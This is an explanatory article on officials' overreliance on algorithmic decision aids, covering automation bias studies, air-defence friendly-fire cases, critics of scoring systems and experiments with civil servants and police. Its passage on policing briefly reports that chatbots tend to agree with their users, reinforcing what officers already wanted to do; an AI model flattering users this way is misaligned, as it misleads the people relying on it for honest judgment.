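# Overreliance on algorithmic decision support in high-stakes government decisions

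## What overreliance on a decision aid means and how it is measured

Overreliance on algorithmic decision support occurs when an official follows a computer's output even though it is wrong and the official could have recognized the error. It matters most where the state uses or threatens physical force to carry out a decision. Judges in many American courts see a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a hearing. Police officers compare a suspect's photograph with a database and receive a name. Military staffs choose targets with software that uses sensor data and intelligence reports to propose what to strike. In most of these settings a person still makes the formal decision, and governments cite that person as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. Critics answer that this safeguard does little if the person tends to accept whatever the software produces.

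Psychologists began studying overreliance on decision aids in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and others later studied it in hospitals and public offices. There is still little evidence from armed forces, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?*, which reports their experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point.

A decision support system, or decision aid, is software that gives a person a score, match, alert or recommendation and leaves the formal decision to that person. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who describe automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking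 and processing". This habit of mind is one cause of overreliance, which is something an official does. Orders, time pressure or a lack of other information can also lead a person to follow a wrong output.

Errors of overreliance take two forms. In an error of commission, an official acts on a wrong output, as when a detective arrests a man because of a false face recognition match. In an error of omission, an official fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when an officer sends no protection to a woman because the software scored her as safe.

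People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's output even when it is more reliable than their own judgment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, summarise earlier research as showing that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise. If that holds for judges and soldiers, overreliance should be least likely in their decisions, so showing that it occurs there requires direct evidence from those settings.

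### Four outcomes

In the simplest case, the system and the official each answer yes or no. The system's output is either right or wrong, and the official either follows it or overrides it, which gives four outcomes. Silence counts as an output, so an official who does nothing because no alert came has followed the system. The natural measure of overreliance is the chance that the official follows the output, given that it is wrong. The acceptance rate, by contrast, is the share of all outputs that officials follow, right or wrong, and agencies can count it much more easily.

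Suppose an aid handles 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Two officials each accept 950 outputs and override 50. The first overrides at random, so on average 45 of the overridden outputs are right and 5 are wrong. The second overrides only when the aid is wrong.

| | Overrides at random | Overrides only errors |
|---|---|---|
| Output right, official follows | 855 | 900 |
| Output right, official overrides | 45 | 0 |
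| Output wrong, official follows | 95 | 50 |
| Output wrong, official overrides | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 140 | 50 |
| Chance of following a wrong output | 95% | 50% |

Both officials have an acceptance rate of 95%. Yet the first makes 140 wrong decisions, 40 more than the aid would have made alone, while the second makes half as many errors as the aid. A high acceptance rate therefore does not by itself prove overreliance. Police in Spain accept about 95% of the scores that a national system assigns to domestic violence cases, but that figure alone does not show whether their decisions are better or worse than the system's.

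Nor is a lower acceptance rate an improvement in itself. With yes-or-no decisions, an override of a wrong output removes one error and an override of a right output adds one, so overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides fall on wrong outputs. (This counts every wrong decision as equally bad, which few people would accept of a needless detention and a missed court date.)

The acceptance rate is informative only when the aid's error rate is known. Suppose an official accepts 950 of an aid's 1,000 outputs. If 100 of the outputs are wrong, the official must have accepted at least 50 wrong ones. If only 20 are wrong, the official could have caught every error, but would also have rejected 30 correct outputs. Outside the laboratory, the error rate is often unknown. For example, a court that jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether he would have come to the hearing if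 released.

Following a wrong output is overreliance only if the person could have known better, so a measurement has to show that the person had access to contrary evidence. Experimenters can ensure this by planting the errors themselves and putting the correct information next to them.

### The cockpit experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Theirs was the first study to do so, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In *Automation*, her final report to the US space agency NASA, Skitka describes in detail an experiment that matches the article in its sample and error rates.

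Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information and that the other instruments were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to give an alert six times, and six times it recommended an action that the instruments contradicted.

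Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). When the aid gave wrong recommendations, its users followed an average of 3.92 out of six (65%). Only one user resisted all six wrong recommendations, and 23% followed every one. The 65% directly measures the chance of following a wrong output when accurate contrary evidence is on the same screen.

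The aid nevertheless did more good than harm. The abstract of the 1999 article states that students without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, Skitka reports 88.67 correct responses with the aid and 83.68 without it. Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. A group can therefore over-rely on an aid and still benefit from it overall. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that checks prescriptions, reports the same pattern. Participants made both kinds of error when the software failed, but made far fewer prescribing errors when its alerts were correct.

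People's stated opinions of an aid were a poor guide to how they used it. The students who had the aid estimated its accuracy at about 82%, when it was actually 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong recommendations. Aviation Today reports a similar gap among professional pilots in a simulator. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire alert, though five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A survey of officials' trust in their software therefore cannot replace a record of what they did when it was wrong.

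In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with crews of two, and varied whether they received instructions to check the aid or a lecture on automation bias. Neither the second crew member nor the training significantly changed how many unannounced events people missed.

Students earning course credit are very different from judges or intelligence officers, and expertise does seem to reduce overreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for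 very experienced readers. The very experienced readers were misled much less often, but even though they read mammograms for a living, their accuracy fell by nearly half when the suggestion was wrong.

The radiologists' first ten images suggest that an aid's track record also affects overreliance. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users keep checking an aid that visibly fails now and then. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, but this goes beyond the finding, which compared constant with varying accuracy.

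Even if they are right, a better aid could still mean fewer wrong decisions. Suppose one aid errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and officials follow half of its wrong outputs, while a better aid errs in only 20 and officials follow 90% of its wrong outputs. Overreliance is higher with the better aid, but officials act on 18 wrong outputs instead of 50. However, they reject only 2 of the better aid's 20 wrong outputs, so human review does little to protect the people those outputs concern.

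### Two air defence errors

Military writers often illustrate the two opposite failures with a pair of accidents. In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed its crew of two. Patriot fire later destroyed a US Navy F-18. The two incidents killed three people, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. The board found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was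 friendly.

Whether the crew could have known better is less clear. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a crew with about one minute to decide. They sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The causes listed by the Ministry of Defence include the training, the firing doctrine, and classification criteria that were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The overreliance was largely the institution's, since it was built into the crew's instructions.

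The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of Patriot's engagements were friendly fire, and Breaking Defense, a trade news outlet, counts two allied aircraft among eleven launches. These figures measure the share of outputs that were wrong among those crews acted on. They leave out the false classifications on which crews held their fire, so the chance that a crew will follow a wrong output remains unknown. Breaking Defense adds that one of the two aircraft, an F-18, was lost after the Army introduced new measures to put humans firmly in control.

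The other accident happened on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf during a gun battle with Iranian boats, killing 290 people. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an instance of harmful algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, an earlier study that Kahn co-wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the same claim.

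The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) does not support this claim. It confirms that the system's data were accurate. They showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting only a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft can send, so the code could not show which kind it was. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that AEGIS "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew had to make that judgment, and one operator had labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" soon after take-off.

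The false identification began partly with a machine reading. An operator's separate display briefly showed a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators concluded that he had left the display trained on the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the signal. They also concluded that he had attached the code to the wrong track. Later, crew members called out a falling altitude while the system recorded a rising one. The large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude, and he relied on his air warfare officer. That officer passed on the crew's reports without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the climb. He later testified that he had no reason to doubt the men who made the reports.

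Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crowe doubted that the altitude report had been decisive, given how little time remained. On either view, the crew acted against correct data, and the accident shows that people can do great harm even when the system they are using works correctly. It is still a poor example of algorithm aversion, because AEGIS had produced no identification for anyone to reject. The captain and his officer placed too much trust in what their colleagues told them.

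## Why officials trust algorithms: the critics' explanations

Psychologists explain overreliance by how much effort it takes a user to check the system and how reliable the user believes it is. Historians, lawyers and sociologists have paid more attention to the agency that bought the software. In their accounts, an agency adopts a score to defend itself against critics, save money or handle more cases, and its officials follow the score because departing from it is slow or risky. Officials may do so without believing the score is right. Training them to be more sceptical will not help if they are mainly worried about the consequences of overriding the system.

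### Mental shortcuts, trust and workload

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) compares two psychological explanations for this bias. One is that people accept the machine's answer to save themselves the effort of finding and checking evidence. The other is that people overestimate machines and so give their outputs too much weight.

Saving effort and overtrusting the machine lead people to treat contrary evidence differently. Someone who is saving effort will not look at it, which Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. Someone who overtrusts the machine may look at the evidence, understand it and follow the machine anyway, which they call strong automation bias. They regard the weak kind as negligence and the strong kind as deference, in which a person treats the machine's judgment as more credible than their own simply because it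 comes from the machine. They accept that deference can be rational, for instance when a system reliably outperforms people at a task they cannot check. They object when an official has good evidence that an output is wrong and follows it anyway, because people in high-stakes posts have a duty to use their own judgment.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe two experiments that suggest strong automation bias happens. In the first, by Rosbach and co-workers, 28 pathology experts estimated percentages of tumour cells with and without an AI's help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. Time pressure did not make such errors more common, but it made them larger. Jovchevski and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at 7%, which is 38 out of 560 estimates. That total includes every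 case in which the AI was right, so when the AI was wrong, experts probably followed it a good deal more often than 7% of the time.

The other experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues, was a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's earlier choices. Among players who had judged that the stranger would very probably not cooperate, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the AI label itself makes people more likely to follow advice, though a game among strangers has little in common with a decision to detain someone.

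A person who switches to the machine's answer may lack confidence in their own, in which case deferring to a system with a good record is sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues respond with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, while the software rates her a high risk. He knows that its data included too few people with incomes like hers, but he defers because the software is usually right. Even if he is unsure of his own judgment, he has a specific reason to distrust this rating. The reply works for this officer, but many officials know far less about how their software reaches its results and have no such reason to distrust it.

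Heavy workload is a separate cause of overreliance. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count an error as automation bias if the person had an unreasonable number of cases to handle, since people cannot use contrary evidence they have no time to read. An official with ten seconds per case may follow the same wrong output as a colleague with an hour, but only the colleague had time to check it. Whoever set the caseload is largely responsible for the hurried official's mistake.

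### Numbers as a defence against outsiders

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) that officials turn to numerical rules when outsiders distrust them. Officials with secure authority can decide by judgment because others accept their discretion, but those without it face the suspicion that every decision is a favour to somebody. If a rule gives the same number whoever applies it, they can answer that suspicion by presenting the decision as a calculation. Porter describes this kind of objectivity as "the use of rules to confine and tame the personal and subjective". He considers a profession that must calculate by rule relatively weak, although people often take calculation as a mark of powerful experts. He describes such a profession's influence as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption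 of impotence".

One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936, the law allowed a flood-control project only if the Corps found that its benefits exceeded its costs. The Corps at first calculated loosely, and the congressmen who oversaw it rarely objected, because they wanted projects for their own districts. Then electricity companies and railways, which competed with public dams and waterways, sent representatives to the hearings to attack the estimates. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, also wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive assigned the project according to the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control, but the two agencies used different methods and reached contradictory results. The open fighting lasted more than a decade. To avoid another such fight, the government moved towards uniform methods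 and brought in economists to apply them.

People can adopt such rules without believing in them. Porter says leaders of the American accounting profession argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures mislead without expert interpretation. They lost, and the profession set up its own standards board so that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, would not dictate everything. A blog's *Book review* (2024) of *Trust in Numbers* quotes one accountant, Walter Wilcox, still objecting in 1941 that costs "give a false impression of accuracy".

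Porter sees some real value in these rules. If tax officials decided by judgment what each person owed, he writes, their decisions would vary sharply from place to place and the public would soon suspect abuse. The Corps had to explain its sampling methods and its assumptions about interest rates, so opponents could challenge the numbers that protected it from charges of favouritism. An agency that buys a secret scoring formula today gets the same protection, but its opponents cannot examine how theScores are calculated.

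There is some evidence that people in the courts value this protection. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk scores particularly reliable predictors of behaviour, but still preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. The survey recorded preferences, not rulings, but it suggests that officials can follow a score they do not trust. American doctors face similar pressure from NarxCare, software they consult before prescribing opioids. A doctor who departs from its recommendations may be flagged as an "overprescriber" and can eventually lose his licence.

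### Hidden assumptions and the look of neutrality

Secrecy is central to the work of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and former hedge fund analyst who left finance after the housing crash (Los Angeles Times, 2016). Her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) is about models that are said to measure things such as a teacher's quality or a convict's risk of reoffending. According to Scientific American's review of the book, the harmful models share three features: opacity (the people they score cannot see how they work), scale (they affect many people) and damage (they do harm, often by worsening existing inequality).

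O'Neil, in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, contrasts these models with the statistics that baseball teams use. The baseball data are public and measure what the teams care about, such as hits and home runs. Statisticians can check their predictions against twelve or thirteen new games a day. People who build harmful models often lack data on the behaviour that interests them, so they substitute proxies such as a person's postal code or use of language. If they also never record when the model was wrong, they cannot correct it.

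The lack of corrective feedback also helps explain why officials defer to algorithms, although O'Neil is mainly concerned with the model. A judge never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so a wrongly high score gives the judge no reason to doubt the next one.

O'Neil's main example from the courts is the LSI-R, which scores convicts on 54 questions (Python Software Foundation, 2017, based on an interview with her). She calls models "opinions embedded in mathematics". A judge might well challenge a probation officer who said a man was dangerous because of where he grew up. The same opinion is much harder to notice, and so to challenge, when it is one of several dozen inputs to a score.

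The sociologist Ruha Benjamin makes a related argument about race in *Race After Technology* (2019). She uses the term "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South, for technologies that "reflect and reproduce existing inequities" while people see them as more objective than the openly discriminatory systems of the past. She argues that discrimination has shaped where people live, what work they find and how often the police stop them, so software that uses such facts can reproduce racial differences without recording anyone's race. Officials and the public, in her account, assume the result is neutral because race does not appear and nobody involved need intend any harm.

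Benjamin distinguishes four forms of the New Jim Code. The most obvious, engineered inequity, covers designs that explicitly work to amplify social hierarchies. *Engineered Inequity* (Benjamin, 2019) gives the example of Beauty AI, a 2016 beauty contest in which software judged more than 6,000 photographs from about 100 countries. The software had learned what counts as beautiful from images that people had already labelled. Of the 44 winners, 38 were white, and only one finalist had visibly dark skin.

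In default discrimination, designers ignore social divisions and so reproduce them. Benjamin (2019), *Default Discrimination*, gives the example of a questionnaire used to estimate whether prisoners seeking parole will reoffend. It asks about their education, jobs, finances and neighbourhoods. Racism has affected all of these, so in her view the score partly measures how much racism a person has been exposed to.

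Coded exposure makes some people hard to see and others too visible. *Discriminatory data*, a book review in Radical Philosophy, describes how the photographic industry calibrated its colour film using only white subjects, so the film distorted dark skin.

Technological benevolence means offering a remedy that ends up extending the harm. One example is Promise, a company in which the rapper Jay-Z invested, which tracks defendants by app and GPS as an alternative to jail. It charges $17 a day, while a county may spend up to $200 a day on a jail cell. In *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice*, Benjamin (2019) accepts that being tracked is arguably better than being locked up, but objects that the product makes it easier to send people back to jail for technical violations and that its charitable image makes it hard to oppose.

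Default discrimination is the form most directly relevant to arrest and detention, because police and courts use these kinds of data. The beauty contest and the film show that a technology can treat people unequally, but neither case required an official to decide whether to follow its output.

### Cost, speed and procurement

The law professor Danielle Citron was among the first to describe what happens when agencies automate decisions about individuals. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), she reported that many American agencies had moved from software that helped staff to software that made decisions itself, including decisions to end medical benefits and food stamps. Saving money was a large part of the appeal. Texas expected its new system to let it cut, within two years, 60% of the workers who assessed benefit claims. Florida reduced the workforce of its department for children and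 families by 43% after automating, which left far fewer workers to finalise the system's recommendations.

Citron argues that such systems also disable the procedures meant to catch their mistakes. American law entitles people to notice of a decision against them and to a hearing. The notice is of little use if the system keeps no record of the facts and rules behind its result, as was true of the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas. Hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. An expert could testify about how the system reaches its results, but courts weigh cost against benefit when deciding whether to require such a safeguard. Deciphering a computer system is expensive, and the gain in any one case is small. Citron objects that this test does not adequately account for the cumulative benefit when one examination corrects many wrong decisions.

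Programmers add errors of their own when they translate rules into code. They routinely change the substance of the rules, usually by accident, and in effect make new policy that no elected official has approved. Buying a system can influence policy even earlier. Citron cites an account of information technology specialists in Massachusetts talking officials out of benefit rules that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

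Thirteen years later, Citron and fellow law professor Ryan Calo returned to the subject in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). They write that underfunded agencies had automated mainly to contain costs, and that a strong tendency to defer to computers limited the value of judicial review. Legislatures and courts let agencies make rules and decide cases because of their expertise, and Calo and Citron argue that an agency gives up this justification for its powers when it hands its judgment to software. They support adopting technology, but only where it strengthens the agency's expertise.

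*Automating Inequality* (2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, examines how the same pressures affect the poor. Eubanks studied an automated system for welfare claims in Indiana, software that ranks homeless people for housing in Los Angeles, and a score for the risk of child neglect in the county around Pittsburgh. Agencies promise that such systems will reduce fraud and keep personal feeling out of decisions. In Benjamin's summary, Eubanks finds that they hurt the most vulnerable people, sometimes with deadly results. The people affected are also among those least able to force an agency to explain its decisions.

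Police forces came under similar pressure. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, traces it to the end of the Vietnam War, when military spending fell and technology companies looked to police departments for sales. By the mid-1970s an economic slowdown had put the police under political pressure over crime and urban decline. Reformers wanted them to collect and analyse large amounts of data on minor offences, and local taxpayers liked the prospect of more effective policing for less money. By the 1990s every force regarded computers as essential.

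### Cognitive surrender and who takes the blame

In a September 2026 essay, Jeffrey Vagle, a law professor at Georgia State University, combines psychological and institutional explanations. He argues that investigators cannot see how a program reached its result, and that a program that presents a single best answer discourages them from looking for others. They then accept the output with little scrutiny, which he calls cognitive surrender, a term from a 2026 working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave. When the output is wrong, the department can blame the tool, which Vagle calls an accountability sink.

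Vagle's example is Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom police arrested in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota after face recognition software matched her to the suspect. She spent more than five months in jail, although she had never been to North Dakota and could prove she was in Tennessee when the fraud took place. The software's manufacturer says police must corroborate a match independently. He acknowledges that nobody knows how much corroboration took place.

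The case shows that police failed to do a simple check, but not why. An investigator may have found the match convincing, been short of time, or relied on another agency. The West Fargo police did attribute part of their error to a "partner agency" that used AI tools. The aftermath also does not entirely fit the idea of an accountability sink, because the department admitted "a few errors" and changed its AI policy, though it did not apologise to Lipps.

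Some of Vagle's psychological evidence is weak. He cites a study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues in which people rated an AI's moral reasoning above that of humans, and he explains the result by their belief that the answers came from a machine. But participants gave their ratings before anyone told them that a computer had written some of the answers, so the ratings cannot show that people admire an answer because a machine produced it. Vagle is more persuasive about chatbots, which tend to agree with their users. Police increasingly use them to write reports and ask about the law. An officer whose chatbot supports what he already wanted to do has little reason to consult a colleague who might disagree.

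Vagle expects the department to escape blame, and the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish writes about the person who receives it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. This can happen when designers, managers and software share control over an outcome but responsibility stays with the nearest human. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators took much of the blame for failing to notice an open valve, but the light on their control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

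Elish's account does not by itself predict overreliance. Operators who expect to take the blame for a machine's mistakes have a reason to check its output. But following the output is safer for them if their superiors punish wrongly overriding the machine more severely than wrongly following it. Her argument also explains how an agency can cite the score when it defends a decision and the official's final say when the decision goes wrong. Ben Green, a scholar of public policy, makes a similar charge against laws that require human oversight of algorithms.

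### Objections and replies

These works contain more evidence about biased models than about deference. O'Neil, Benjamin and Eubanks describe what systems produce and whom they harm, but they rarely measure how often officials follow a wrong output when they could have known better. A racial disparity can come from the model alone or also from how officials respond to it. Suppose a score wrongly marks 40 of 100 harmless Black defendants and 20 of 100 harmless white defendants as dangerous. If judges follow half of the wrong marks in each group, they detain 20 Black defendants and 10 white ones, and the two-to-one ratio comes entirely from the model. If they follow three-quarters of the wrong marks for Black defendants and a quarter for white defendants, they detain 30 and 5, a six-to-one ratio with the same model.

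Citron's work partly answers this objection. When software ends someone's benefits automatically, it can cause harm without any official deferring to it. Even when an official signs the decision, staff cuts and missing records may leave that person with nothing to check it against. This argument is convincing for welfare systems, but it does not settle the question for a judge who has the defendant in front of him or a detective who could check by phone.

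The critics also seldom compare the model with an official who decides without it. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue in *Noise* (2021) that the result of a case depends on who decides it far more than people realise, and they favour rules and algorithms as a remedy. The critics concede much of this. According to The American Scholar's introduction to an excerpt from *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil points out that models which predict reoffending have kept sentences "more consistent—and often, shorter". Eubanks does not claim that human caseworkers are less biased than machines, and Benjamin refers to numerous studies in which caseworkers discriminated. If unaided officials do worse than a flawed model, following its score could reduce the number of unjust decisions. The most thorough comparisons of models with unaided officials concern judges.

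One reply is that a flawed score affects people in every court that uses it, while a prejudiced judge affects only those in one courtroom. Uniform errors are easier to find and correct, but only if the agency lets outsiders examine the system, which is why O'Neil and Citron emphasise the problem of secrecy. Some police organisations go further and argue that automation makes officers more accountable. Vagle accepts that this may be true of certain uses, but thinks hidden methods and automation bias will offset most of the benefit, though he doesn't measure the effect of either.

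Benjamin would also reject the usual way of making such comparisons, which is to check whether a prediction matches recorded crime. Those records depend on where the police have chosen to look, so a model could match them perfectly and, in Benjamin's view, still be unjust. Her reply is strongest for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly find by searching people. It is weaker for missed court dates, because a court notices an absence whether or not the police were watching the defendant.

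### Four claims to test

The critics' arguments lead to four claims about how officials and institutions behave. Evidence from real decisions could support or refute each one separately.

1. Officials follow wrong outputs even when they could have known better. The claim fails in any setting where officials catch most of the errors, or where they largely ignore the system.

2. They do so unevenly by race. Part of this would be selective adherence, which means following an output more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person. A model that produces more false alarms about Black people is not enough to prove it. Researchers have to compare how officials respond to the same output about people of different races.

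3. Institutions use the output as cover. Signs of this include a rule that officials must justify an override but not an acceptance, and an agency that blames the software or a junior employee after a mistake. An agency that publishes its system's errors and compensates the people they harmed would count against the claim.

4. Acting on outputs generates data that seem to confirm them. Police who go where a program sends them will record offences there, and those records may become the program's next data. Benjamin accordingly proposes the name "crime production algorithms" for software that predicts crime. This feedback loop need not run in the same direction everywhere. If police protect a woman because a score marks her as being in danger, the protection may prevent the attack, and the correct prediction will then look like a false alarm.

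## Experiments with civil servants and military cadets

Experiments can test whether people follow an algorithm's advice against other evidence, and whether they do so more readily when the advice counts against someone from a minority. Researchers give two groups the same information and change only the source of the advice or a person's name. Few of these experiments involve government employees, but those that do have had more reassuring results than the critics would predict. Dutch civil servants followed advice from an algorithm less often than advice from human consultants, and West Point cadets accepted wrong advice less often than civilians of their age. However, caseworkers at American charities made many more mistakes when a chatbot gave them wrong answers, even on questions that most of their colleagues could answer unaided.

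### A score that contradicts a written report

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked participants to imagine sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written report by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

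One teacher had a score of 4 and the others had 6 and 8, but the worst report always belonged to one of the teachers with a higher score. Dismissing the teacher with the 4 therefore meant following the score against the written evidence. The task was based on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a good record.

Ordinary citizens can sit on Dutch school boards, so the first two studies recruited members of the public. The third recruited civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and defence, among other sectors. The table gives the share of participants who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

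| Study | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two studies are small enough to be due to chance. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow a score if it came from an algorithm. In every study, more than three-quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst report.

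Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice, which is a narrower question than whether officials over-rely on algorithms. Someone who trusted both far too much would show no bias on this test. The task also has no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether following the score was an error. If the score was 95% accurate, most participants probably trusted it too little. The citizens ignored the consultants' scores about as often as the algorithm's, which suggests that they found a written explanation more convincing than a number alone.

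### The same score under a different name

The second and third studies also tested for selective adherence by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Half of the participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and the other half saw El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent.

Among the citizens in the second study, 12.3% dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this difference as evidence of selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The test is legitimate because they registered their prediction in advance, but the usual two-sided test gives p = 0.083, above the conventional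 limit of 0.05. When they excluded people who had not read the task properly, the rates fell to 9.5% and 7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

The evidence is weaker still for algorithms. Participants who believed that consultants had produced the scores dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name 12.9% of the time and the one with the Dutch name 6.2% of the time. Among those who believed an algorithm had produced them, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Nearly all of the ethnic gap came from the group with human advice, but the study was too small to show that people treat the two sources differently.

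Experiments on criminal justice by Green and Chen, cited by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, give more direct support. Members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and they followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

The civil servants in the third study dismissed the low-scoring teacher 5.0% of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% of the time when she had a Dutch one, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

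The Dutch childcare benefits scandal may explain their answers. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm to select benefit claims for closer inspection, with nationality as one of the risk factors. Officials checked the flagged claims by hand and could ask applicants for more information. Even so, the authority wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary report appeared in December 2020, the government resigned in January 2021, and the survey went out in February. A third of the civil servants named the scandal as an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made them more alert to the dangers of algorithms and to ethnic discrimination.

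One comparison supports this view. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% followed the consultants' score, a difference that could be due to chance. But these people may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, and there was no survey of civil servants before the scandal. Participants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced because they belonged to a survey panel with links to the government.

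The scandal shows that a manual check can fail to remove a model's bias. According to a newspaper report that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc quote, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. That ruling alone does not prove selective adherence.

### Police officers

Experiments with people who make arrests are rare. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen studied how recommendations from a predictive system affect the judgment of Dutch police officers. *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023), a summary from their research project ALGOPOL, reports that officers kept to their own view when the system contradicted it and trusted the system only when it agreed with them, even if the recommendation came with an explanation. Officers who respond this way would rarely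 change their judgment because software contradicted it, whether that judgment was correct or mistaken, and a system that shared their mistake could make them surer of it.

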